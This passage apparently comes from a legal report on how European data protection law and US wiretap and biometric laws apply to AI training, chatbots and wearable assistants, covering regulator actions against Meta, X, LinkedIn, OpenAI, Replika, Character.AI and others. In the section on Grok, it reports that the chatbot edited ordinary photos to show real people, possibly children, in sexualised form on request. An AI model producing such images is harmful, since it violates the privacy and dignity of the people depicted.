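The Board also considered what happens to a model whose developer broke the GDPR in training it. It separated cases by who uses the model and whether the model still contains personal data.

If the wearable's maker trained a model unlawfully on customers' conversations, and the model still contains personal data, regulators must decide case by case whether using it in the maker's own product is also unlawful. They consider whether training the model and running the product serve separate purposes. If the maker relies on legitimate interests for the later use, the balancing test also takes into account that the training had no legal ground.

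If the maker instead licensed the model from another developer, it would have to check, in proportion to the risk, that the developer had not trained it unlawfully. It could ask where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found an infringement. Developers seldom disclose their training data in detail, so this check is difficult to do well, and a small company will mostly rely on what its supplier says.

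Finally, the developer might train a model unlawfully and then make it truly anonymous before using it. The GDPR would no longer apply to the model, and the unlawful training would not affect its later operation. Critics can fairly object that this rewards a company for breaking the law first and fixing the problem later. The Board replies that regulators can still punish the training. They can fine the company, restrict the processing, or order it to erase part of the dataset or, where proportionate, the whole model. The FTC has obtained similar deletion orders in the United States.

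### What the DPC changed

The DPC is lead authority for many of the largest technology companies, so its interventions have largely decided how these rules work in practice.

| Company | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Planned to train on EU adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts from June 2024 | Began in May 2025, still with public posts, after longer notice, an easier objection form and more filtering |
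| X | Was training its Grok chatbot on EU users' public posts | Agreed in August 2024 to stop using posts it had processed since 7 May |
| LinkedIn | Planned to train on members' data from November 2025 | Kept the date but used fewer kinds of data from a shorter period, with filters for sensitive groups |
| Several unnamed companies | Planned to train on private messages reached through AI agents | Promised by December 2026 not to do so |

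Meta told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) about its plan in March 2024 and announced a pause that June after the DPC raised concerns. The DPC asked the Board for its Opinion in September, and Meta revised its proposal once the Opinion appeared. According to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta notified all users in both 2024 and 2025 and kept the objection form open for more than a year. It made the form work inside its apps and in every European country. It also told users how to switch all their old posts from public to private, removed identifying details from the training data and filtered the model's output.

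These are real improvements, and Meta lost almost a year, but the plan's main features remain. Meta still trains on users' public posts unless they opt out. People who appear in someone else's post, including those with no account, cannot easily use a form built around accounts.

The follow-up is harder to judge. In May 2025 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) expected Meta to report that October on how well the safeguards worked. The DPC's *Annual Report 2025*, published in June 2026, gives no such date and states that Meta's report is due once the company completes a training run with European data.

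In August 2024 the DPC took X to the Irish High Court under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act, which lets it seek an urgent order to suspend or restrict the use of data. It had never used the power before, and no lead authority in the EU had taken such action, according to The Irish Times' *X stopped using EU user data to train its AI tool*. Within days X gave the court an undertaking covering public posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. The case ended in September, when X agreed to keep to the undertaking permanently.

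The action stopped X's use of the data after discussion had failed to do so. But the undertaking covered the posts X had collected, and the DPC did not secure a public commitment to remove what Grok had already learned from them. The case also did not settle whether the training was lawful. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into that question, examining X's legal ground, its notices and its reuse of posts for a new purpose, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). The DPC has a separate inquiry into images that Grok generated.

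LinkedIn approached the DPC in March 2025, eight months before it meant to start training. After the DPC objected to several parts of the plan, LinkedIn reduced the types of personal data and the span of years it would use. It also strengthened the measures that keep out the data of members under 18, and added filters for pages and groups likely to hold sensitive material, such as trade union discussions. These changes went further than Meta's because LinkedIn gave up some of the data. The DPC also required a report on the safeguards within five months of the start of training.

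The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has taken its firmest position on private messages. On 4 December 2026 it announced that several companies had planned to train models on data drawn from email and direct messages through AI agents, and that they had committed not to. *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) describes such training as a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR. An agent that can read its user's inbox also reads messages from other people, who probably do not know that the agent exists and so have no practical chance to object.

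The same reasoning would apply to the wearable, which records anyone who talks to its owner. Its maker should not expect to be able to train on those conversations just because the owner ticked a consent box.

The DPC did not name the companies or publish the wording of their commitments, so outsiders cannot check compliance. The commitments concern training, so an agent may still read messages to carry out a task, subject to the GDPR's other rules. Only some of the companies have promised not to train on special category data, and the DPC is still negotiating with them over that and other issues.

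### Voluntary supervision and its critics

Apart from the court action against X, these changes came out of supervision, which the DPC describes as a voluntary "quasi-regulatory sandbox". The Data Protection Commission (2026) says it dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, from companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft, TikTok and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Most of these engagements ended in recommendations.

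The Irish Data Protection Commission's (DPC) work on AI has grown quickly. Deputy commissioner Cathal Ryan told a Dublin conference in May 2026 that AI made up a quarter of the DPC's engagement with companies, and that generative AI made up 79 percent of that, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. Generative AI therefore accounted for about a fifth of the DPC's engagement with companies.

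Transparency is the most common problem, and Woollacott reports that it came up in 72 percent of the supervision function's decisions. The other main concern of the Data Protection Commission (DPC) was how companies use legitimate interests to justify training. By June 2025 the DPC had made 97 recommendations on AI to companies including Google, Pinterest and Airbnb, according to its *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025). A regulator applying for an award has a reason to present its work favourably, and the count does not show how much each recommendation mattered.

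Engagement is voluntary, but the Data Protection Commission (DPC) often initiates it. The DPC reports that it had 352 direct engagements with technology companies in 2025 and started 200 of them. One engagement began in February 2025, when OpenAI told the DPC about its plans for ChatGPT Agent, which can compare flights or book a restaurant for its user. Officials read the impact assessment and asked for a technical demonstration of the system's back end so they could see the safeguards. OpenAI then revised a help page, made the introductory screens more specific and added a warning that users should keep an eye on the agent. The product launched in the EU in July. Although officials had looked closely at the system, the changes the DPC lists are all to the explanations OpenAI gave users.

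One argument for supervision is its speed. The DPC opened its inquiry into TikTok's transfers of European data to China in September 2021 and imposed fines of €530 million in 2025. TikTok appealed, and in June 2026 the High Court upheld the findings but left the amount of the fines for a later judgment, McCann FitzGerald reports. LinkedIn, by contrast, changed its plan within eight months, before it had trained on anyone's data. Because data is hard to remove from a trained model, people are better protected when a regulator acts before training than when it wins a case five years later.

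Critics distrust the DPC's closeness to the companies it regulates, and its enforcement record gave them reason to. In 2023 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that the EDPB had overruled 75 percent of the DPC's decisions in EU-wide cases and demanded tougher action, according to The Irish Times' *Three quarters of Irish data watchdog’s data privacy decisions since 2018 overruled* (2023). That figure covers a small number of formal decisions, all made before the disputes over AI training, so it is weak evidence about how the DPC supervises companies.

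A better criticism of supervision is that it normally produces no draft decision, so the other national authorities have nothing to object to. In formal cases, their objections can lead the Board to order the DPC to widen an investigation. The EU's General Court confirmed that power in January 2025, when it rejected a challenge by the DPC. The DPC gathered other authorities' comments on Meta's plan, but it was free to decide what to do with them.

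The public also can't learn from supervision whether a company is obeying the law. The DPC publishes summaries, but the impact assessments, the correspondence and most of the recommendations stay private. It has expressly declined to approve Meta's or LinkedIn's training or to find it compliant, and says the same applies to all its engagements. It nevertheless concluded that no further intervention was needed for now in LinkedIn's case. A company can treat that conclusion as permission, but a user who wants to challenge the training has no decision to appeal.

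Supervision also depends on the regulator's enforcement powers. Meta and LinkedIn had reason to listen to the DPC because it could have gone to court, and after August 2024 they knew it was willing to.

### The Cologne ruling

Courts can test these outcomes when someone sues the company directly. The consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta's training days before it was due to start. The court refused on 23 May 2025.

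The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training its models and saw no less intrusive way to do it that would be equally effective. In weighing that interest against users' rights, it gave weight to Meta's plans to use only public posts, which search engines could also find, and to remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. Users had learned of the plan in advance and could object or make their posts private. The court noted that the DPC shared its view and had not taken action against Meta.

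The court's treatment of sensitive data is easier to criticize. It reasoned that users who publish facts about their own health or politics on a public profile have manifestly made them public. A post may also reveal such facts about somebody else. In that case, the court held, the ban on processing sensitive data applies only once that person asks for removal, an approach borrowed from a Court of Justice ruling on search engines. But a search engine can delist a page after a complaint, whereas Meta cannot readily remove a fact from a model. The person would also first have to discover that somebody had posted about them.

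The consumer association had sought an urgent order, so the court examined the law and evidence only in summary form. Its ruling on the injunction was final, but it does not bind courts in other countries, and the Court of Justice has not yet considered its reasoning. In August 2025 another German court, in Schleswig-Holstein, rejected a Dutch foundation's application against Meta because the matter was not urgent enough. It did not decide whether the training was lawful.

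The Cologne court's reliance on the DPC's position is a little uncomfortable. The DPC's decision not to intervene helped Meta in court, even though the DPC had avoided any finding that Meta complied with the GDPR.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that would settle some of these questions. It would state in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI, unless another law requires consent. Companies would still have to pass the balancing test. They would also have to minimise the data they use, give people more information and offer an unconditional right to object.

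This part would change less than its opponents fear, because Opinion 28/2024 already accepts legitimate interests for training. Arguing that training needs consent in principle would become harder, and the unconditional opt-out, now a recommended safeguard, would become mandatory.

The proposed exception for special category data would matter more. A developer would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data and remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could keep the data as long as it didn't appear in the model's answers or reach third parties. This would give developers a way around the 2023 Court of Justice ruling on mixed datasets. Supporters can argue that the exception only reflects what already happens in every large training run. But the developer would be the first to decide whether removal takes disproportionate effort, and it has an interest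 in deciding that it does.

A third change would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. A developer that bought data with the names replaced by codes could then argue that the GDPR did not apply to its training. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor urged legislators in February 2026 to reject the change.

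The changes will become law only if the Parliament and the member states' governments both agree. They were still proposals on 21 September 2026, when The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) reported Schrems's warning that everything people have entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use". His warning overstates the changes, which keep the balancing test and the right to object, but it fairly describes their direction. Until the changes become law, a developer has to comply with the current GDPR, including its strict rule on sensitive data.

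## Running a chatbot under data protection law

The GDPR still applies after training, because a chatbot uses personal data whenever someone talks to it. The maker of the wearable assistant is responsible for what owners tell it, what it picks up from bystanders, and what it says about people who have never used it.

The company must give owners a privacy notice when it collects their data. The notice must explain in plain language what the company does with the data and on which legal ground, who else receives it, how long the company keeps it and what rights people have.

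The duty to keep personal data accurate is harder to meet. Anyone can demand the correction of an error about themselves. Suppose the assistant falsely tells an owner that a local dentist lost her licence for fraud. The company could find and edit a false entry in a customer database, but the model generated this claim from its weights, so there is no entry to edit. The company can block answers that mention the dentist, but the model may repeat the claim when someone words the question differently. A taskforce of EU regulators concluded in 2024 that warning users about possible errors helps with transparency but does not satisfy the accuracy duty.

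Regulators have not yet ruled on what would satisfy it. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained to Poland's authority about invented biographical details in ChatGPT's answers, and noyb filed a complaint in Austria. Neither complaint had led to a published decision by March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

The GDPR has no general requirement to check users' ages. If an online service relies on consent, a parent must give it for a child under 16. Some countries set a lower limit, which can go down to 13. Regulators also infer a need for age checks from the broader duty to account for risks when designing products.

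If personal data leaks, the company must notify the regulator within 72 hours of finding out, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also warn the people affected if the risk to them is high.

A company that uses people's conversations to choose advertisements needs a legal ground for that purpose, separate from the one that lets it answer their questions. The stricter rules on special category data also apply.

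A regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the GDPR's basic principles or its rules on legal grounds or people's rights. A company with a turnover of €3 billion therefore faces a maximum of €120 million. The limits are half as high for some other failures, including reporting a data breach late or not carrying out a required impact assessment.

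### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other users' conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of it from press reports. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI cut off access there. The Garante could act without going through a lead authority because OpenAI did not yet have a recognised establishment in the EU.

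The Garante set its conditions for lifting the order on 11 April, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published an explanation for users and non-users of how it trained its models, and had given Europeans an opt-out form. It asked existing Italian users to confirm that they were old enough and new ones to enter a date of birth. People could also ask OpenAI to delete false statements about them, although it said it could not yet correct them. The age check was the weakest of these changes, since a child can enter a false date.

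After continuing its investigation, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024 and published the decision that December. It found that OpenAI had begun training without identifying a legal ground for it, had an inadequate privacy policy and lacked age checks. OpenAI had also not reported the bug to the Garante or run the information campaign that the regulator ordered in April 2023. The Garante told OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

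OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period. The Cross-Border Data Forum article also questions the amount, which was close to the €20 million that the Garante had imposed on Clearview AI, a company known for mass facial recognition. However, the article considers the findings difficult to contest.

OpenAI challenged the decision in the Court of Rome on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the decision entirely.

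### Why the court annulled the fine

Tribunale di Roma (2026) upheld OpenAI's first ground, that the Garante had no power to decide the case. Judge Damiana Colla began with the GDPR's usual rule that a lead authority handles cross-border processing. The Garante was entitled to open its sanctions case in January 2024 because OpenAI had no lead authority then. But on 15 February 2024 the DPC formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment, and the DPC became the lead authority.

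The GDPR does not specify what happens to a case already under way when a company sets up its main establishment. The judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which she treated as authoritative although it is not binding law. Under that opinion, the company gains the benefit of the one-stop shop and the case moves to the new lead authority, unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The Garante did not make its decision until more than eight months after Ireland became lead authority, so it should have sent the case to the Irish authority.

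The Garante had forwarded only the material on breaches it considered to be continuing. It kept the material on breaches it considered complete before 15 February 2024, arguing that the one-stop shop did not cover them. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. The EDPB had written that its opinion concerned "mainly" continuing breaches, and she read "mainly" as describing the most common situation without excluding others.

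She also objected on practical grounds that a regulator would have to decide whether each breach had ended, which is part of the merits, before it knew whether it could hear the case. Different regulators could then handle different parts of one company's conduct.

The Garante also argued that the law in force when the breaches occurred should govern. The judge replied that the law had not changed, but the facts had, because OpenAI now had an Irish establishment. She also did not think any exception applied, such as those for purely local cases or urgent measures. Other national authorities had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

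Because the first ground settled the case, the court did not consider the other nine. It therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully, or whether the €15 million fine was too high. OpenAI had challenged only the later decision, so the 2023 block was not at issue. The judge left each side to pay its own costs because the question was new.

In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Christakis and Monga (2026) dispute the judgment's reasoning. They accept that a continuing breach should move to the lead authority, but they doubt that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If it cannot, the judgment took the case away from the only regulators that could have decided it. They suggest the question may need to go to the EU's Court of Justice.

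The judge's concern about dividing a case is reasonable, but this objection is serious. The EDPB chose its cut-off partly to avoid situations in which no authority considers itself the lead, and a reading that left OpenAI's launch with no competent regulator would defeat that aim. Ireland could test the point by opening a case, which OpenAI could then challenge in the Irish courts.

The Garante said in March 2026 that it could not decide whether to appeal until it had read the court's reasons. It apparently has not appealed. Garante Privacy's *Press Room*, a list of its main English press releases, includes no announcement of an appeal up to late July, and ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a law firm's analysis from June, does not mention one. The firm expects the DPC to take up the allegations.

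The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has not announced an inquiry into the 2022 launch of ChatGPT. None of the new inquiries it listed for 2025 concerned OpenAI. Its known work with OpenAI, such as the review of ChatGPT Agent, has been supervisory and has not examined the launch.

### DeepSeek, Replika and Character.AI

The Garante has also acted against smaller or more distant chatbot companies, with mixed results.

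| Chatbot | What the Garante did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | Blocked it in February 2023; fined its maker €5 million in 2025 | Maker challenged the decision in court |
| DeepSeek | Blocked it in January 2025 | Block still in force in March 2026 |
| Character.AI | Fined its maker €158,000 in July 2026 and ordered changes | Maker had 120 days to report on compliance |

The Garante asked the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek for information on 28 January 2025 and blocked the service two days later, after they answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. OpenAI had changed ChatGPT to get back into Italy, but DeepSeek did not make a similar effort, so the block remained. Blocking a service gives a regulator good leverage only over a company that wants access to the market. The block also covers only DeepSeek's own service, so anyone can still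 download its open models and run them elsewhere.

About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek in parallel because it has no EU establishment. Christakis and Monga point out that, on the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end every pending case by having an establishment recognised a month before the first fine. That would be a cheap defence for any company expecting a large penalty, but the establishment would bring the company under a regulator with full powers over its later conduct.

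Replika lets users create a virtual friend, therapist or romantic partner. Garante Privacy's *AI*, a press release of May 2025, reports that Replika's US maker, Luka, had not identified a legal ground for its use of data as of 2 February 2023, and had no age checks although it claimed to exclude minors. Luka added age checks after the Garante blocked Replika, but they still had several defects when the Garante tested them. The Garante ordered Luka to comply with data protection law and opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

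The Character.AI case dealt more directly with the product. Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* (2026) lists the faults as poor information for users, a late impact assessment, late appointment of an EU representative and weak protection for minors. The company corrected some of these during the investigation. The Garante imposed a small fine of €158,000 and ordered the company to improve its age checks, make minors' accounts private by default and fix the cooling-off period that should stop a blocked child from signing up again.

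### What people tell a chatbot

Two decisions in late 2026 dealt with users' conversations with chatbots. One followed a complaint to Belgium's Autorité de protection des données (APD) about an app for making personalised chatbots, whose maker trained its model on users' chats. On 17 November, *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD* announced that the authority had ordered the app to comply with the GDPR.

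The authority accepted legitimate interests as the ground for training on ordinary conversations because improving the chatbot's answers was a genuine need, users could reasonably expect it, and the company had safeguards in place. But sensitive conversations required explicit consent, which the company had not obtained. It had also failed to explain clearly how it used these conversations.

The company received a reprimand and has four months to comply. If it misses that deadline, it must pay €1,000 a day for each of two breaches, or €730,000 for a full year's delay on both. A large developer could afford that, but the amounts seem reasonable for an app that had already begun to correct its notices.

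In practice, ordinary and sensitive conversations will be difficult to separate. A user who asks for a recipe may mention diabetes in the next message. The company can ask every user for explicit consent or try to filter out sensitive messages before training, though a filter will miss some.

The other decision concerned advertising. The Regional Court of Cologne ruled on 17 September 2026 against Snap Group Limited, the London company that provides Snapchat in Germany. The company used what people typed into My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, to select advertisements. The court prohibited this processing without a valid legal ground, according to Rijo (2026), in *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats*. It also banned pre-ticked boxes for advertising consent and the default selection of alcohol and gambling as advertising topics in minors' accounts. Each violation could cost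 the company up to €250,000.

The orders cover only the practices visible in three screenshots, including the pop-up that users saw before their first chat. Snap could therefore try again with a new screen and proper consent. The ruling came almost three years after the German consumer federation sent its warning letter in October 2023. Snap may appeal, but the federation can enforce the orders in the meantime if it puts up €20,000 as security. The federation brought the case itself, without waiting for a lead authority. Two German data protection authorities contributed only written opinions, and the court adopted some of their reasoning.

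### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on X. Around the start of 2026, users discovered that it would edit photographs to undress people on request. *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images* (Chan, 2026) reported that Grok put women in transparent bikinis or revealing clothes, and that researchers believed some of the images showed children. *Collateral Damage* (Privacy International, 2026) notes that users needed only ordinary photos that people had posted online.

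A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, and editing it is a use of that data. The GDPR therefore protects the person in the picture, even if they have no account on X and don't know that Grok exists.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) notified X's Irish company on 16 February 2026 that it was opening an inquiry. According to the DPC (2026), the inquiry covers Article 5 of the GDPR (basic principles), Article 6 (legal grounds), Article 35 (impact assessments) and Article 25, which requires companies to build data protection into their products by design and by default.

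The last two may be the easiest to prove because they concern whether the company assessed the risk of such images before release, when that risk was already well known. In October 2025 the Garante had ordered an immediate stop to Clothoff, an app that produces fake nude images. According to Garante Privacy (2026), the company that runs Clothoff is based in the British Virgin Islands.

Clothoff had no lead authority, whereas X's is the DPC because its European headquarters is in Dublin. The DPC talked to X for several weeks and then opened an ordinary inquiry. It did not publicly seek an urgent court order like the one it had requested against X in August 2024, perhaps because X had already restricted the tool. It has not announced a decision.

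Other authorities used other laws. In January the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content. The Commission enforces that duty itself and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February and summoned Musk for questioning, and Spain's government asked prosecutors to investigate X, Meta and TikTok over AI-generated images of child abuse. Britain's privacy and media regulators each opened an investigation. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January.

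X first limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but still let subscribers do so. In mid-January it said it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in bikinis and similar clothing, even for subscribers. Both restrictions came before the Irish inquiry. Public anger and the threat of action in many countries at once are a likelier explanation for them than the GDPR alone. Chan reported in February that European authorities were still not satisfied.

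In September 2026 a survivor of child sexual abuse alleged that Grok had used photos of her to generate new illegal images (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*). Musk has denied knowing of any "naked underage images" from Grok.

### Fines and product changes

In 2023 authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany opened investigations into ChatGPT, and the EDPB created its taskforce. According to a Cross-Border Data Forum article published the day after the Rome ruling, one regulator's representative said the regulator's decision on OpenAI was ready, but it never appeared. By March 2026 the only final decision on ChatGPT's launch was the Garante's decision to fine OpenAI, which the Rome court had just annulled. Days earlier, a Luxembourg court had annulled a €746 million GDPR fine against Amazon, while largely accepting that Amazon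 had broken the rules.

The subtitle accurately describes ChatGPT but goes too far for generative AI as a whole. The Replika fine concerned the company's practices in February 2023, soon after ChatGPT's launch, and Luka's challenge had not overturned it when the article appeared. The Character.AI fine and the Belgian order came later. However, these cases involve small sums and fairly small companies. No European regulator has a surviving decision that a leading developer broke the GDPR by training or launching a general-purpose chatbot.

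The same article credits regulators with ChatGPT's privacy notice, training opt-out and age check, as well as Meta's year-long pause and X's undertaking on Grok. OpenAI would probably have made some of the ChatGPT changes eventually without the Italian block, but it is unlikely to have made them within four weeks. The changes did not depend on the fine, so its annulment gave OpenAI no legal reason to reverse them.

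The article is less convincing when it attributes OpenAI's decision to establish itself in Europe partly to regulatory pressure. According to the Rome judgment, the Irish subsidiary dates from 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian block and before the taskforce existed. Pressure may have hastened the subsidiary's recognition as the EU establishment, but OpenAI also had much to gain, as the annulment later showed.

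Regulators can still get quick changes without a formal decision. In November 2026, after a request from the DPC, X suspended training models on information that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had collected about other people. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) cites POLITICO's report that X confirmed the suspension. But such a request gives other companies no reasoned ruling to follow, and the regulator has to ask again next time.

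The Belgian decision may therefore matter more than its penalty of €2,000 a day suggests. Any chatbot maker can use its rule for ordinary and sensitive conversations, which a regulator has now applied to a real product. The parties have 30 days to appeal, so a court may overturn this decision too.

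## Recording conversations and recognising faces

A wearable assistant hears people who never chose to deal with its maker. In the United States, wiretap laws govern whether it may record them, and biometric laws in a few states govern whether it may identify them by voice or face.

The federal Wiretap Act allows a recording if one participant in the conversation consents, and that participant can be the person recording. A wearable's owner can therefore usually record their own conversations without asking. About a dozen states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, generally require everyone's consent.

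One-party consent has limits even under federal law. If the owner leaves the wearable running in a meeting room and walks out, nobody left in the conversation has consented to the recording. Consent also doesn't count if the purpose of the recording is to commit a separate crime or tort (a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy). *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a suit against Granola, an AI note-taker, that relies on this exception. The plaintiff argues that Granola's alleged breaches of California law cancel its customer's consent. If judges accept that argument broadly, one-party consent will protect AI companies very little. Granola can answer that its purpose was to sell a transcription service, which is not a crime or a tort.

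California's Invasion of Privacy Act, passed in 1967, has three provisions that plaintiffs use against AI products. Section 631 forbids intercepting communications in transit over a wire. Section 632 forbids recording a confidential conversation, including one held in person, without everyone's consent. Section 632.7 covers calls that involve a mobile or cordless phone, whether or not they are confidential. People can sue for $5,000 per violation without proving a financial loss.

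Most in-person speech that the wearable picks up would fall under section 632. A conversation in a friend's kitchen is probably confidential, but an order shouted across a bar probably isn't. When the owner takes a phone call, the other two sections may also apply.

### Tool or eavesdropper

A participant in a conversation is not eavesdropping on it, even when using a tape recorder. AI vendors argue that their software is like the tape recorder, because a business is entitled to listen to its own calls and the software only helps it do so. Plaintiffs reply that, unlike a tape recorder, the software sends the conversation back to the vendor.

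Federal judges in California have split between two tests for whether a vendor is an eavesdropper. Under the extension test, it is one only if it uses the conversations for its own purposes, while under the capability test it is enough that it could do so.

*Ambriz v. Google* concerns a Google product that answers customer service calls with a virtual agent and transcribes calls handled by people. In June 2024 the court dismissed the first complaint, about a call to Verizon, because section 631 exempts telephone companies and their agents (*Ambriz v. Google LLC*). The amended complaint also covered calls to Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot, and on 10 February 2025 the court let it go ahead. Google said it did not train its models on the calls unless its business customers agreed. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that the court considered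 this irrelevant because the alleged capability to do so was enough.

The court had a textual reason for that choice. One clause of section 631 already punishes the use of intercepted information, so reading a use requirement into the other clauses would make little sense. FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the “Technological Capability” to Violate California’s Privacy Laws* adds that Google's terms helped the plaintiffs because they let Google use the call data with a customer's permission, from which the court inferred that Google was able to use it.

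The capability test has a practical advantage, because a caller cannot see what a vendor does with a recording. But almost any company that processes audio on its own servers could keep it, so the test comes close to treating every cloud service as an eavesdropper. A vendor that has promised not to use the data, and kept that promise, should be in a better legal position than one that trains on every call.

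Other judges have followed the Ambriz approach. In August 2025 Judge Susan Illston applied the capability test to ConverseNow, whose AI takes pizza orders by phone, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). A San Diego court did the same that November in a case against the call-analysis company Invoca. The plaintiffs in that case also alleged that Invoca actually used the data.

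Federal law has been more favourable to vendors. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) contrasts the Invoca ruling with a January 2026 Illinois decision about RingCentral, which transcribed and analysed calls to dental clinics. The Wiretap Act excludes interception by a communications provider in the ordinary course of its business. RingCentral sold an "AI-powered business communications platform", so the court regarded the AI analysis as part of the service. The wearable's maker might not qualify for this exclusion, because it sells an assistant and is not obviously a communications provider.

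Otter.ai makes a note-taker that joins online meetings and transcribes them. In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee allowed the main claims against the company to proceed under federal, California and Illinois law. Otter argued that it acted only for the customer who had invited the note-taker. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the court found it plausible that Otter had kept conversations and used them to develop its own models. That allegation would satisfy either California test, so Otter is in a weaker position than a vendor accused only of being able to do so.

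The judge did dismiss the claims alleging computer hacking, and found that several plaintiffs had not shown a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). The plaintiffs may amend their complaint.

Granola captures sound directly from the user's computer, so no bot appears in the meeting. Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026), in *The Wave Continues to Build*, note that the plaintiff never used Granola and that she quotes its website's promise that others in the room "won't know it's there". Advertising a wearable as discreet would give plaintiffs the same kind of evidence.

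Companies have two main defences left. One is to argue that the plaintiff lacks the real injury that federal courts require. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), an appeals court rejected a claim about software that tracked a visitor's activity on a shopping website. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* suggested that this ruling could undo cases like *Ambriz*, but it has not done so yet. Judge Lee held that secretly recording and keeping private conversations was an injury. In July 2026, another judge dismissed a complaint about Google's Gemini reading users' email and chats because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini accessed, and they have since amended the complaint. Some plaintiffs avoid the problem by suing in state court, where the injury rules can be looser.

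The other defence is that callers were notified. In June 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the third amended Ambriz complaint, arguing that Home Depot, Verizon and the other businesses had told callers that outside providers helped record calls (MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026)). The dispute is over how much a caller must be told. A woman suing SoundHound, whose AI answers calls for Chipotle, heard a notice that the call "will be recorded", but says it did not indicate that a separate AI company would keep her words to improve its models. These rulings decided only whether a complaint, if true, described a violation, so a company could still win at trial.

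### Voiceprints and faceprints in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry. Before collecting one, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. The Act generally covers a numerical template computed from a photograph or recording to recognise the person, though not the ordinary photograph or recording itself.

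The wearable could transcribe a visitor's speech without making a voiceprint. If it learned to label that visitor as "Anna" in later transcripts, it would probably make one. Courts are still working out when processing someone's voice creates a voiceprint. In June 2026 a judge refused to end a claim that Meta collected voiceprints, because the parties still disputed whether its recordings could identify the plaintiff (Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*). In September another judge dismissed a separate voiceprint suit against Meta because the user had accepted its terms when he opened an account (Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*). A visitor who never opened an account with the wearable's maker would not have accepted its terms in this way.

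The Act sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, and people can sue without proving any harm beyond the violation. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle that each scan is a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The legislature responded in August 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same biometric in the same way.

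Suppose a shop assistant in Chicago wears the device to work, and on each of 200 shifts it makes a voiceprint of the same colleague without a release. The colleague's maximum claim against the maker changes as follows.

| Violation | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent collection | 200 × $1,000 = $200,000 | $1,000 |
| Reckless or intentional collection | 200 × $5,000 = $1,000,000 | $5,000 |
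| Negligent collection, plus sending each voiceprint to the same outside company | 400 × $1,000 = $400,000 | $2,000 |

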